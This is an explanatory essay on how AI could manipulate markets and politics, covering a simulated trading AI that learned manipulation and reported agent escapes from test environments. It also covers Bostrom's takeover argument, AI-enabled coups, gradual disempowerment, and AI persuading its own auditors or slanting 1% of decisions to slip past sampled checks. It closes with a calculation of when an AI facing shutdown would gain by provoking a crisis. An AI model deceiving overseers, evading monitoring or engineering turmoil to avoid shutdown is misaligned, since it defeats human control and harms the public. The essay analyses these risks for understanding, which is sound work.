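The AI was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 10,000 random lists of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one or do nothing. The algorithm tested every list in a simulated market, kept the 400 most profitable, and mixed and altered the rest. It repeated this process for 1,500 generations, running 15 million simulated markets in total.

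Following the winning list, the AI bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. Simulated investors who followed trends bought because the price was rising, so it kept climbing after the AI had slowed its own purchases. The AI then sold its shares to them at the higher price. Mizuta had given the AI only the goal of making money and had not programmed this strategy or any other.

Mizuta also tested the algorithm with fixed prices, as traders do when they try out a program on historical data. The AI's trades could not affect the price, so manipulation could not make money, and the AI bought the share when it was cheap. This suggests that an AI trained only on past prices is unlikely to discover manipulation, while one that learns from live trading or a realistic simulator might.

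The experiment shows that such a discovery is possible but not how likely it is. Mizuta ran the evolutionary process only once. Every simulated market had the same 900 investors with the same random choices, so the AI could learn exactly how they would respond, which no real trader can. These investors could also put up to 100 times as much weight on recent trends as on the share's value, and the simulation had no regulator. But today's language models were presumably trained on plenty of text about market manipulation, so they would not need 15 million attempts to arrive at it.

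### When a crisis is profitable

The Bank of England describes a more dangerous possibility, in which an AI trader learns that it earns more during periods of market stress and so acts to make them more likely. Suppose the AI has bet on falling prices and finds that it earns most when indebted funds have to sell. It might then sell when buyers are scarce, to push the price down far enough to force those sales, and buy back at the lower price. Its owner would see the profit, but perhaps no obvious sign of how the AI had made it.

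This is a small-scale case of misalignment, because the owner wanted profit and did not intend to damage the market. The Bank presents it as a scenario and gives no example of it happening. Mizuta's result makes it more plausible, because his AI learned to profit from other traders' reactions to its own trades. Causing a general panic is still much harder than slightly moving the price of one share, and an AI that tried could lose money, because other investors might buy instead of selling. The danger grows with the amount of money an AI controls and with the number of heavily indebted funds in the market.

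### Breaking in

A cyberattack can do damage without any of these market reactions. In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the G20's finance ministers. He called advanced AI's effect on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" among the risks that such AI poses (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He warned that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of this risk (quoted in Muncaster, 2026), and was especially worried about the few technology companies that serve much of the financial system.

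European regulators had reached similar conclusions in July. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, expected AI to strengthen cyber defences eventually, but to favour attackers in the short to medium term. The Bank of England made a similar argument in a report the same day, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). An attacker can use a newly discovered flaw at once, but a bank usually has to test a repair before installing it on the systems that handle its customers' money.

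Some attacks may not involve a human attacker. Muncaster points to several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had breached three companies this way. None of these incidents caused a financial crisis, but they show that an AI could hack a firm without anyone telling it to.

### From one failed service to stalled payments

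Breaking into one company would not necessarily stop the services that the rest of the financial system relies on. But banks share suppliers of cloud computing, security software and, increasingly, AI models. According to SiliconANGLE, Bailey is concerned that a breach at one such supplier could compromise several financial institutions at once.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty software update, which caused temporary failures in many services, including important banking and payment systems. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, cites an estimate of about $5.4 billion in financial losses. The financial system coped, but a cyberattack could do more damage. CrowdStrike was trying to fix the problem, whereas an attacker would try to prolong it and might also corrupt the backups.

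A halt in payments can spread to banks whose own systems still work. Suppose three banks each hold $20 million in cash. Today Bank A has to pay Bank B $100 million, B has to pay Bank C the same amount, and C has to pay A the same. On a normal day the money circulates and every bank ends with the cash it started with. If A's computers fail, B has only $20 million towards its $100 million payment, and C then runs short too. None of the three has made a loss, but wages and supplier payments that companies were due to make that afternoon may not go out.

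A central bank can lend B the missing $80 million if it can tell what B is really owed. An attack that alters records could therefore be worse than one that only shuts computers down. If the banks' records disagree and nobody knows which are correct, lenders cannot tell a sound bank from a failing one. Bailey's letter urges firms to be able to rebuild their systems on blank machines ("bare metal"), but this would help only if they also had a clean copy of their data.

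Trading could also stop if firms doubted their price data. During the 2010 flash crash, firms withdrew partly because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real, although investigators did not think that data delays were the main cause of the crash. An attacker who tampered with a widely used price feed could create the same doubt deliberately, and it might last for days.

None of this has happened on a scale that threatened the financial system. The Bank of England said in 2025 that recent ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, had hit several financial firms and suppliers without affecting financial stability. But if AI makes attacks faster and larger, as Bailey fears, those cases are a poor guide to the next few years.

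### The price of AI shares

In its letter, the Financial Stability Board also warns about AI companies' share prices. These could fall sharply without any manipulation or cyberattack if investors come to expect lower earnings from the companies.

Such a fall could spread for several reasons. Randall notes that AI companies and the large cloud providers invest in one another, so losses at one can reduce the value of others. Investors are also using more borrowed money, including through funds that ordinary savers can buy. Some of these funds promise twice the daily movement of a share or index. After a fall, they must sell shares the same day to bring their exposure back to twice the fund's value, when other investors are also worried.

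Much of the money for AI projects comes from hedge funds and private lenders, which regulators watch less closely than banks. In an interview for *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026), Zhang Tao of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, said that a market correction could unfold much faster than earlier banking crises did.

High prices and heavy borrowing also make deliberate attacks more dangerous, because a shock that investors would ignore in a calm market could force many of them to sell. These conditions would also make it harder to establish what caused a crash. If AI shares fell by a third in the week of a cyberattack, investigators might struggle to tell how much of the fall came from the attack.

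## Could political manipulation and market turmoil feed each other?

Political and market turmoil can feed each other without anyone manipulating either. In Britain in 2022, a budget announcement set off a crisis in the bond market, and the prime minister announced her resignation 27 days later. There is no documented case of someone deliberately causing a political shock, profiting by trading on it and spending the profits on more influence. People have tried to manipulate the odds on election betting markets, but in the larger markets the odds recovered within hours or days.

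### From politics to markets

Investors follow politics because governments set taxes, regulate companies and borrow money. Prices reflect an expected election result before it arrives, so they move mostly on surprises. Brazilian markets crashed in October 2026 after President Lula's surprise election win, according to Political Wire (2026).

Such surprises need not concern the economy. Amburgey (2025), in *How Election Shocks Impact Markets*, measured sudden changes in US presidential candidates' chances of winning. Apart from election results, the largest came from events such as scandals and debates. These changes immediately moved share prices in industries that the two parties would treat differently, such as energy and defence. A manipulator could exploit this by fabricating a scandal, which is much easier than fabricating a recession.

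### Voting after financial crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examines the link from markets to politics, using the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries since 1870 and the dates of 103 financial crises. It counts only systemic banking crises, so a brief fall in share prices would not qualify. Far-right parties, which it tracks from 1919, won about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Far-left parties made no comparable gain.

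The size of the effect depends on the method. The far-right vote share was 4.9 percentage points higher after a crisis than in all other years in the same country, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 9.5 points. For the period since the Second World War, the difference was 3.8 points, and that estimate is more precise. When the vote is instead tracked from the start of a recession, it rises by about 30% over five years, which is less than 2 points for a party on 6%.

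*The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary by Funke and colleagues, reports that most of the political effects of a financial crisis disappear within a decade. The 2008 crisis may be an exception, since far-right voting was still high ten years later, according to History News Network. Street protests also more than double after a crisis, and parliaments split among more parties. Funke and colleagues cite research showing that uncertainty about government policy is especially high after crises, and they think it may slow the recovery. A crisis can therefore weaken a government, which may then prolong the economic damage.

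These findings don't prove that crises cause people to vote for the far right. Years of reckless lending under a complacent government, for example, might produce both a crisis and angry voters. Lost income alone is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers found much smaller political effects after other deep recessions. Many of the 103 crises struck several countries at once, as in the 1930s and 2008, so they are not independent tests, but the pattern holds when the researchers exclude those two episodes.

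Evidence from Germany comes closer to showing cause and effect. *Financial crises and political radicalization* compares places by their exposure to the banks that failed in 1931. The Nazi vote rose more in places with greater exposure, especially in cities with a history of antisemitism. A change in the national mood cannot easily explain that difference, but 1930s Germany is an extreme case.

Ordinary market movements may affect votes too. Crane, Koch and Lin (2024) found in *Real Effects of Markets on Politics* that, in US presidential elections, counties where more people own shares are more likely than other counties to back the incumbent party after the market has done well. A manipulator would struggle to exploit this with a false report, because a fall that reverses in half an hour barely changes returns for the year.

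### The British gilt crisis of 2022

Gilts are British government bonds. The crisis began when Kwasi Kwarteng, the finance minister in Liz Truss's new government, announced large tax cuts without saying how the government would pay for them. He also published no independent forecast of their effects, which added to investors' doubts.

| 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 September | Kwarteng announces £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts |
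| Following days | Gilt yields rise by more than 1 percentage point in four days |
| 28 September | The Bank of England says it will buy gilts, and the 30-year yield falls from as high as 5.1% to under 4% |
| 14 October | The Bank's purchases end, and Truss dismisses Kwarteng |
| 20 October | Truss announces her resignation |

A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields rise when prices fall. Many pension schemes had put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed to buy more gilts than the schemes could afford on their own. Suppose a fund has £40 million of its own money, borrows £60 million and buys £100 million of long-dated gilts. If yields rise by 1 percentage point, those gilts might lose a fifth of their value. The fund's stake would halve to £20 million, and its gilts would be worth 4 times its stake, up from 2.5 times.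 To get back to 2.5 times, it must either sell £30 million of gilts or get £12 million from the pension schemes.

*What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) explains that many schemes had the money but could not get it to the funds quickly enough. The funds sold gilts instead, which pushed prices down and forced more sales. The paper estimates that these sales caused half of the fall in gilt prices and that government policy probably caused the rest. The funds sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks, and three firms made 70% of those sales, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*.

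No AI or manipulation was involved, but the case shows how quickly a political decision can cause market turmoil that helps to bring down a leader. Truss fell partly for other reasons, including a divided party. Some people also dispute the budget's part in the crisis. The Green House Think Tank points to another cause, the strain on pension funds as the Bank of England tightened its policy. British banks stayed fairly stable (Wilkins, 2024), so the episode would probably not count as a financial crisis in the study by Funke and colleagues.

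A manipulator would find this episode hard to copy. The tax cuts were real, so no denial could calm investors, whereas the White House ended the April 2025 rally by denying the false tariff report behind it. A forged budget might start the same forced sales, but only if investors believed it for long enough.

### Trading on a shock of one's own making

Anyone who knows that a political shock is coming can place a bet on how prices will react, and the person who plans to cause the shock knows first. The likely profit on an election is easy to estimate:

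price change = change in a candidate's chance of winning × difference the result makes to the price

In an invented example, an influence operation costs $600,000, the annual budget of the most ambitious project in Russia's Fish Food operation. It raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. An energy company's shares would be worth 10% more if she won than if she lost, so they should rise by 0.02 × 10%, or 0.2%. A backer who holds $100 million of the shares makes $200,000, a third of what the operation cost. If every round earned back a third of its cost, the profits would pay for a second round of $200,000 and a third round of about $67,000, and total spending would never exceed $900,000. For each round's profits to pay for another round of the same size, the backer would need to hold at least $300 million of shares.

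A position that large is difficult to trade because buying it pushes up the price before the shock and selling it pushes the price back down. An ordinary 1% daily move would also gain or lose the backer $3 million, five times the expected profit. Investigators can search trading records for people who placed unusually large bets just before the news, but they may be slow. US authorities took five years to charge Navinder Sarao over his trading on the day of the 2010 flash crash.

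Real decisions offer much larger profits. *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter et al., 2024) estimates that forced sales lowered gilt prices by around 10%, roughly half of the total fall. A £100 million bet against those gilts could therefore have made about £20 million, but only people who knew the budget in advance could have placed it with much confidence. This makes the loop more plausible for someone who can shape government policy than for an outsider who spreads rumours. An AI that helped ministers draft a budget would have the same advance knowledge.

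### Moving the odds on an election

On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 68 cents implies a chance of roughly 68%. News organisations increasingly quote these odds, and readers can easily confuse them with polls. In July 2026 a poll of Maine's Senate race put the Democrat ahead by 49% to 46%, while Polymarket gave the Democrats a 68% chance of winning, according to Tufts Now's *could prediction markets replace election polling* (2026). Both figures can be right, because even a small lead in the vote makes a candidate the favourite to win.

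Prediction markets let people profit from events they can influence. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that some traders who had bet on an asset's price traded the asset itself near the deadline to push the price their way. Polymarket later began using an average price over a period, which makes this much harder. In politics, Kalshi fined Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress, and suspended her for three years for trading on her own race, as Levy (2026) reported in *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races*.

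A wealthy supporter might also accept a loss to make a candidate look like the favourite, hoping to attract donations or discourage the other side's voters. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied real attempts to move the odds and made some themselves. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a site that mostly used its own currency.

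| Market | Attempt | How long the odds stayed distorted |
|---|---|---|
| New York betting markets, 1880–1944 | Political operatives allegedly bet to make their candidates look stronger | Days |
| Iowa Electronic Markets, 2000 | Researchers placed random bets worth about 2% of all trading | A few hours |
| TradeSports, October 2004 | One trader cut George W. Bush's odds from 54% to 10% in three minutes | Less than an hour |
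| Manifold, 2023–24 | Researchers moved the odds in hundreds of markets by 5 points | More than half of the shift remained after 60 days |

Manifold's markets were small, with an average of 27 traders when the researchers placed their bets. In markets with more traders than usual, 33% of the shift disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. A modest shift may also last because other traders take it as a sign that someone is better informed. A follow-up in which traders could win real money gave broadly similar results, but those markets were small too.

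Kalshi's chief lawyer told Levy that in a busy market with strong traders, manipulated prices "will snap back". The evidence supports this for presidential races, but much less for minor ones. AC Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* found little trading in most of the thousands of smaller markets. Ten accounts made 17% of trades by value in Polymarket's congressional markets.

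Large bets are not necessarily manipulation. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump and temporarily pushed up his odds on Polymarket, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) recounts that the economist Rajiv Sethi suspected manipulation but withdrew the suggestion once the trader's identity and motive were known. The paper also found that Kalshi's busiest traders in 2024, who accounted for 93% of the volume, did not bet in line with the politics of their home areas. Kalshi's odds also beat the leading poll-based forecasts of the presidential race, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Trump won all seven battleground states and any forecaster who leaned towards him would have done well.

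### From the odds to the voters

Manipulated odds affect politics only if people hear about them. The 2004 attack on Bush's odds cost about $20,000 and was covered in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that the attack may have succeeded as publicity. But journalists reported that a single investor had caused the fall, so the coverage is unlikely to have made Bush's opponent, John Kerry, look stronger.

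*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 173.7 million trades with news coverage in 2024 and 2025. After a sudden move of at least 5 points, journalists quoted a market's odds about a third more often than in its ordinary weeks. Real news could explain much of this, since it both moves odds and gives journalists a reason to write.

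The study also estimated the cost of moving a market's odds enough for journalists to quote them. In the most prominent fifth of markets, about $57,000 of trading typically accompanied a 5-point move, and journalists quoted the odds within a week of about 7% of sudden moves. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about $820,000 for each move that reached the news. Obscure markets were far cheaper to move, but journalists quoted them so rarely that the cost per quoted move was about the same. A manipulator could recover part of the money by selling the contracts later, so a campaign or a government could afford it.

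The evidence that odds change votes is thin. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) argues that publishing a candidate's probability of winning confuses people and discourages them from voting. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites earlier work that found the effects of forecasts on behaviour to be mixed and often overstated. A manipulator also could not be sure which candidate would benefit, because the favourite's supporters might stay at home.

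The clearest harm so far is to trust in election results. After Spencer Pratt lost the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, right-wing influencers cited prediction-market odds that had favoured him to reach the next round as evidence of fraud. Some of the misleading posts carried "paid partnership" labels, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). Kalshi has since told its paid partners not to question official results. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) reports a survey of likely voters in which more than a third said they would have less confidence in an election if its outcome differed from the odds. Such differences are inevitable, because even when the odds are accurate and nobody cheats, about 20 of every 100 candidates with an 80% chance of winning will lose.

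### How much of the loop has anyone observed?

In the gilt crisis, politics disrupted markets and markets then changed politics, completing the loop, but nobody planned it. The case for a deliberate loop combines evidence from separate events. False reports have moved share prices, traders have distorted election odds, and voters have turned to the far right after banking crises. Nobody has shown one actor causing such events in sequence, or using the profits from one political shock to pay for the next.

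The separate effects also differ greatly in size. The best-known false reports moved markets for minutes, while the voting studies concern banking crises that did years of damage. Even someone who caused a real crisis could not be sure who would benefit. Far-right parties gain on average after such crises, but in Britain in 2022 the centre-left Labour Party pulled far ahead in the polls.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A small successful loop might look like a lucky trade and a separate well-funded campaign unless investigators connected the two. For now, the costs and risks make a self-financing loop unlikely for most outsiders, but an AI that could trade profitably enough to fund itself would make one more likely.

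## What would superintelligence add to what present AI can do?

Greater intelligence would probably help an AI most with planning, keeping secrets and winning over a few well-placed people. It would help less with capturing the attention of millions of voters, whose time is limited. Nobody can test this directly, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. The main arguments for a much larger danger concern ways of gaining power that hardly depend on persuading the public.

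### Bostrom's argument

The best-known account of what a superintelligent AI could do is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom picks out six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation would let the AI recruit supporters and talk its way out of confinement. Strategy would let it pursue a distant goal against opposition. The AI would not need all six abilities at the start, because if it were good enough at AI research, it could give itself the social skills it lacked.

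Bostrom calls an AI's ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that could out-argue any living person would not reach that level if thousands of people, working together and with AI systems of their own, could answer its arguments.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* outlines the central argument of Bostrom's book. One premise is that a superintelligence would be able to bring any resources on earth, including people, under its control. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence does not determine goals, so a highly intelligent system could have a trivial or harmful one. A third, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different goals call for the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Money and political influence help with almost any goal, so an AI might interfere in politics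 without having any political views.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the inference from intelligence to power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A superintelligence might have as much power over people as people have over mice, or only as much as elephants have over mice. Some members of the reading group similarly argued that people became powerful mainly by building up knowledge over many generations. But an AI starts with much of that knowledge from its training, so this point is less reassuring than it seems.

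The argument is strongest if one system pulls far ahead of the others before anyone can respond. If the leading developers stay within a few months of one another, as they are now, no single AI is likely to outmatch everyone else combined.

### Power for a small group

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could help a few people, or even one, seize control of a country. Coups have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, and that check disappears if AI does their work.

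The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people in the army and the civil service with AI systems personally loyal to the leader. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the government then uses. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

All three routes require other people to give AI a lot of authority or to let one group get far ahead. An army that kept people in charge of its weapons, or bought its AI from several competing companies, would be much harder to capture. A secret loyalty would also have to go undetected in tests by the developer and its customers, but it is uncertain how well such tests would work on a system cleverer than the testers.

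An 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar describes a quieter version in which elections continue. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whichever candidate offers the most generous handouts. AI systems run by large technology companies influence who stands for office. Behind the scenes, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads. Voters accept this because they are getting richer.

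### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that nobody plans. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

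If AI takes over this work, these pressures weaken, and losses in one area make losses in another harder to repair. A company that replaces most of its staff with AI can spend some of the savings on lobbying against an automation tax and on advertisements promoting automation. Its former workers now face a richer opponent and can no longer threaten to strike. If the government supports them with regular payments, they rely on it for income, while it no longer needs their taxes.

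Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, where rulers who don't need to tax their citizens can more easily ignore them. Norway grew rich on oil but remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when the money arrived. However, Norway still needs people to staff its police and ministries, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about a state that needs hardly anyone.

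This argument requires neither superintelligence nor an AI that disobeys, since every system could be doing what its owner asked. More capable AI would speed up the process and leave fewer jobs that only people can do. But people would keep their votes for much of the process and could use them to slow it down. It is hard to say how far the process has gone without measuring it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking it, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes.

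### Which limits would give way?

Present AI systems face several limits in influencing large numbers of people, and a more intelligent system would overcome some of them more fully than others.

There is little evidence on how much more persuasive an argument could be than those the best human persuaders make. Today's AI beats skilled persuaders largely by writing more, but its average reply already takes more than a minute to read, so to do better, a superintelligence would have to make each word more persuasive. That may be possible, because skill clearly affects how persuasive people are. The best of the 275 individuals whom Hackenburg and colleagues assessed, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, about twice the average for members of the public. But AI held to human speed and length only equalled the debaters. This may be because both were near the limit of what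 a short written conversation can achieve, or only because the models of 2026 had not reached that limit.

The number of people an AI can reach depends more on whether it has an audience than on how intelligent it is. A superintelligence could build an audience by making films and news that people prefer, as Tegmark's fictional Prometheus did, but it would be competing for the fixed number of hours people have. In the eight-week field experiment, most conversations gave the chatbot no opening to mention politics. A more intelligent chatbot would not have changed what people wanted to talk about, though it might have found smoother ways to change the subject.

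Superintelligence is more likely to overcome the limits that trust places on persuasion. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose. People check a claim against their existing beliefs, the reasons given for it, and the speaker's competence and intentions. On this view, propaganda works mainly when it tells people what they are already inclined to think. Many who repeat a wild rumour don't act as if it were true. In 2016 a man took a rifle to a Washington pizzeria that online rumours had linked to child abuse, but most believers did far less, such as posting hostile reviews.

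Mercier's account fits the finding that AI persuades people with facts and reasons, but it is harder to reconcile with the finding that listeners could not tell accurate AI partners from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially disagreed with the position and 3.7 among those more favourable to it. This may partly be because people who already agree have less room to move. Knowing more about the issue reduced AI's lead only slightly, from 7.0 points to 5.4.

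Vigilance also protects people better from strangers than from a source with a long record of being right. An AI that had given someone sound medical and financial advice for ten years would have earned trust by Mercier's own tests. It could then mislead them about one important matter, and they would have little reason to check.

Secrecy would become easier mostly because AI can replace accomplices. If each of 100 conspirators has a 1% chance of giving the plan away, the chance that nobody does is about 37%, compared with 95% for five conspirators. However, the results of a plan are harder to hide than the planning. A propaganda campaign has to reach readers, and exchanges keep records of trades. Investigators could also use AI to search those records.

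Even a system that predicts events well would earn little from a correct forecast in a small market. Suppose an AI knows that a candidate has a 55% chance of winning when Polymarket's price implies 50%. If it spends $57,000, roughly the amount Ibrahim and Zaki associate with a 5-point move in a prominent market, and pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents, it pays an average of about 52.5 cents for contracts worth 55 cents, for an expected profit of about $2,700.

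Share and currency markets are far larger, so the same skill would earn more there. In the discussion that follows *Superintelligence 8*, one participant argues that governments would shut down electronic trading before they let a single AI own much of the world. That seems plausible if the AI were making trillions of dollars. But American political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-made advertisements in 2026, and an AI could earn that much without provoking a shutdown, because a successful hedge fund can make the same amount without alarming anyone.

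### Predicting how people will react

A manipulator also has to predict how people will respond, and forecasting contests offer some evidence of how well AI can do this. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of leading AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals on questions about real events. In the table, a score below zero means the professionals did better.

| Period | AI team's score |
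|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The gap in the last row is far too small to distinguish from zero, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he had changed his mind (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville, 2026). He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support his new view.

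A second test gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

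Good Judgment's other objection, which matters more for finance, is that the AI system that did as well as the market in a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions relied heavily on market prices. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders shifted towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising rates. Good Judgment's forecasters hardly changed their predictions, and they were right. An AI that follows the market cannot profit from the market's mistakes, and in a panic it would probably move with everyone else.

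These results show that AI can forecast about as well as very good human forecasters, which is far short of predicting how a whole society will behave. They are also little evidence of how much better a forecaster could become. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasting skill has no absolute scale, because even a perfect record means little if the questions were easy. Contests also don't test whether a forecaster knows how to cause an event, as a manipulator must. A forecaster could estimate the chance that a minister will resign without knowing which forged letter would cause the resignation.

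Some events may be impossible for any intelligence to predict. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. They divided most of the participants into eight groups, and each person could see what others in their own group had downloaded. One song of middling quality came first in one group and 40th in another. The groups began under the same conditions, but small early differences grew as people copied one another.

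When small errors grow like this, much better information extends a forecast only a little. Suppose errors in forecasting public opinion double every week. Ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000, so an AI whose initial error is 1,000 times smaller than an analyst's can forecast only about ten weeks further ahead. If its initial error is a million times smaller, it gains about 20 weeks.

A manipulator may not need to see far ahead. An AI that could measure opinion every hour and adjust its messages might steer a long campaign without predicting every shift in opinion. This would work less well for a bank run or a coup, which may be over before the AI could correct a mistake.

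### When only a few people matter

Some important decisions depend on very few people. The Los Angeles air-quality regulator rejected rules on gas appliances by 7 votes to 5, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. An AI that advises an official could influence such a vote without saying anything false, for instance by leaving an option out of a briefing.

A superintelligence would also have far more time to influence someone than a chatbot in an experiment. In the large trials, giving the AI personal details about people made it little more persuasive, but each trial involved single conversations of about ten minutes. An adviser that worked with a minister every day for two years could learn which colleagues the minister trusts and which mistakes the minister fears repeating. Researchers have not tested anything like this. Ministers do have human advisers and political opponents who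 would challenge bad advice, but their second opinion would be less useful if it came from the same model.

The few people an AI tries to persuade might also be those responsible for keeping it safe. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. An auditor who expects to be misled should be harder to persuade than a survey volunteer, but may depend on the AI's own explanation of what it did.

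An institution that lets AI run its daily work faces another risk. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the opacity of AI systems, the number of decisions they make and limits on outside access can together overwhelm existing oversight. For example, a benefits office's AI might decide 10,000 cases a week while staff check a random 100. If the AI deliberately slanted 1% of its decisions, staff would see about one slanted case a week, and it would look like an ordinary mistake. Even if they became suspicious, they could not easily switch the system off once the people who used to do the work had left.

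A widely used assistant combines several of these advantages. The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI company would need to be only slightly better than people at persuasion to gain political power, because it can already reach nearly a billion people. Its models also write software that runs almost everywhere, so the company could hide spyware in that software to learn what officials and rivals were doing. The essay adds that dictators have taken power in troubled times with only human abilities.

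The historical point is a good one, although for every dictator who succeeded, many others must have tried and failed. Stealth persuasion had only a weak effect in the field experiment, which suggests that an assistant's reach would be most useful for something other than changing opinions. Exploiting its access to private information and other people's computers could give the assistant's owner more power than millions of slanted answers, but would probably be treated as a more serious crime if discovered.

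### Reasons to expect resistance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think intelligence brings less power than Bostrom supposes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also doubt that people perform most tasks badly enough for AI to far surpass them. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

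The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. The AI team was 20 points behind the professionals in the quarter when the essay appeared, and roughly level by summer 2026. The prediction about persuasion remains mostly untested. AI beat professional canvassers at persuading people to give away part of a £1 bonus, but that is a tiny sacrifice. Fraudsters already talk some people out of their savings, so the important question is whether AI could do the same to many people at once.

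Slow adoption may also offer less protection than it did with electricity. Factories had to install new machinery to use electric power, but a developer can give everyone who uses its assistant a more capable model on the day it is released. Courts and armies will probably adopt new models more slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies best to them.

Other AI systems could defend people against a manipulative one. They could check its claims, argue the other side, and find flaws in software before an attacker does. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, says that AI agents "may be cure as well as cause" of democracies' troubles, but warns against depending on them. Rival systems help only if they are nearly as capable as the attacker and people use them. Systems built on the same model could also share its flaws, or even its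 hidden aims, in which case many apparent defenders might fail together.

### Would a misaligned AI want a crash?

A financial crash seems an odd thing for an AI to want. Bostrom argues that an AI with almost any goal would want to keep running and to gain resources. A crash could cut off the investment that pays for its expensive chips and data centres, or stop the factories that make the chips. It could also wipe out any wealth the AI had built up. An AI that was quietly gaining money and trust would normally do better if everything stayed calm. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret and pretends to be well-behaved until it is ready to act.

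An AI has more reason to want disorder if it expects people to shut it down. In a hypothetical example, the chance of a shutdown is 80%, so the AI has a 20% chance of surviving without a crisis. A crisis would distract the authorities and halve the chance of a shutdown to 40%, but it would also carry a 30% risk of destroying the AI's power supply or hardware. The AI's chance of surviving would then be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If the original chance of a shutdown were only 10%, the same crisis would cut the AI's chance of surviving from 90% to about 67%.

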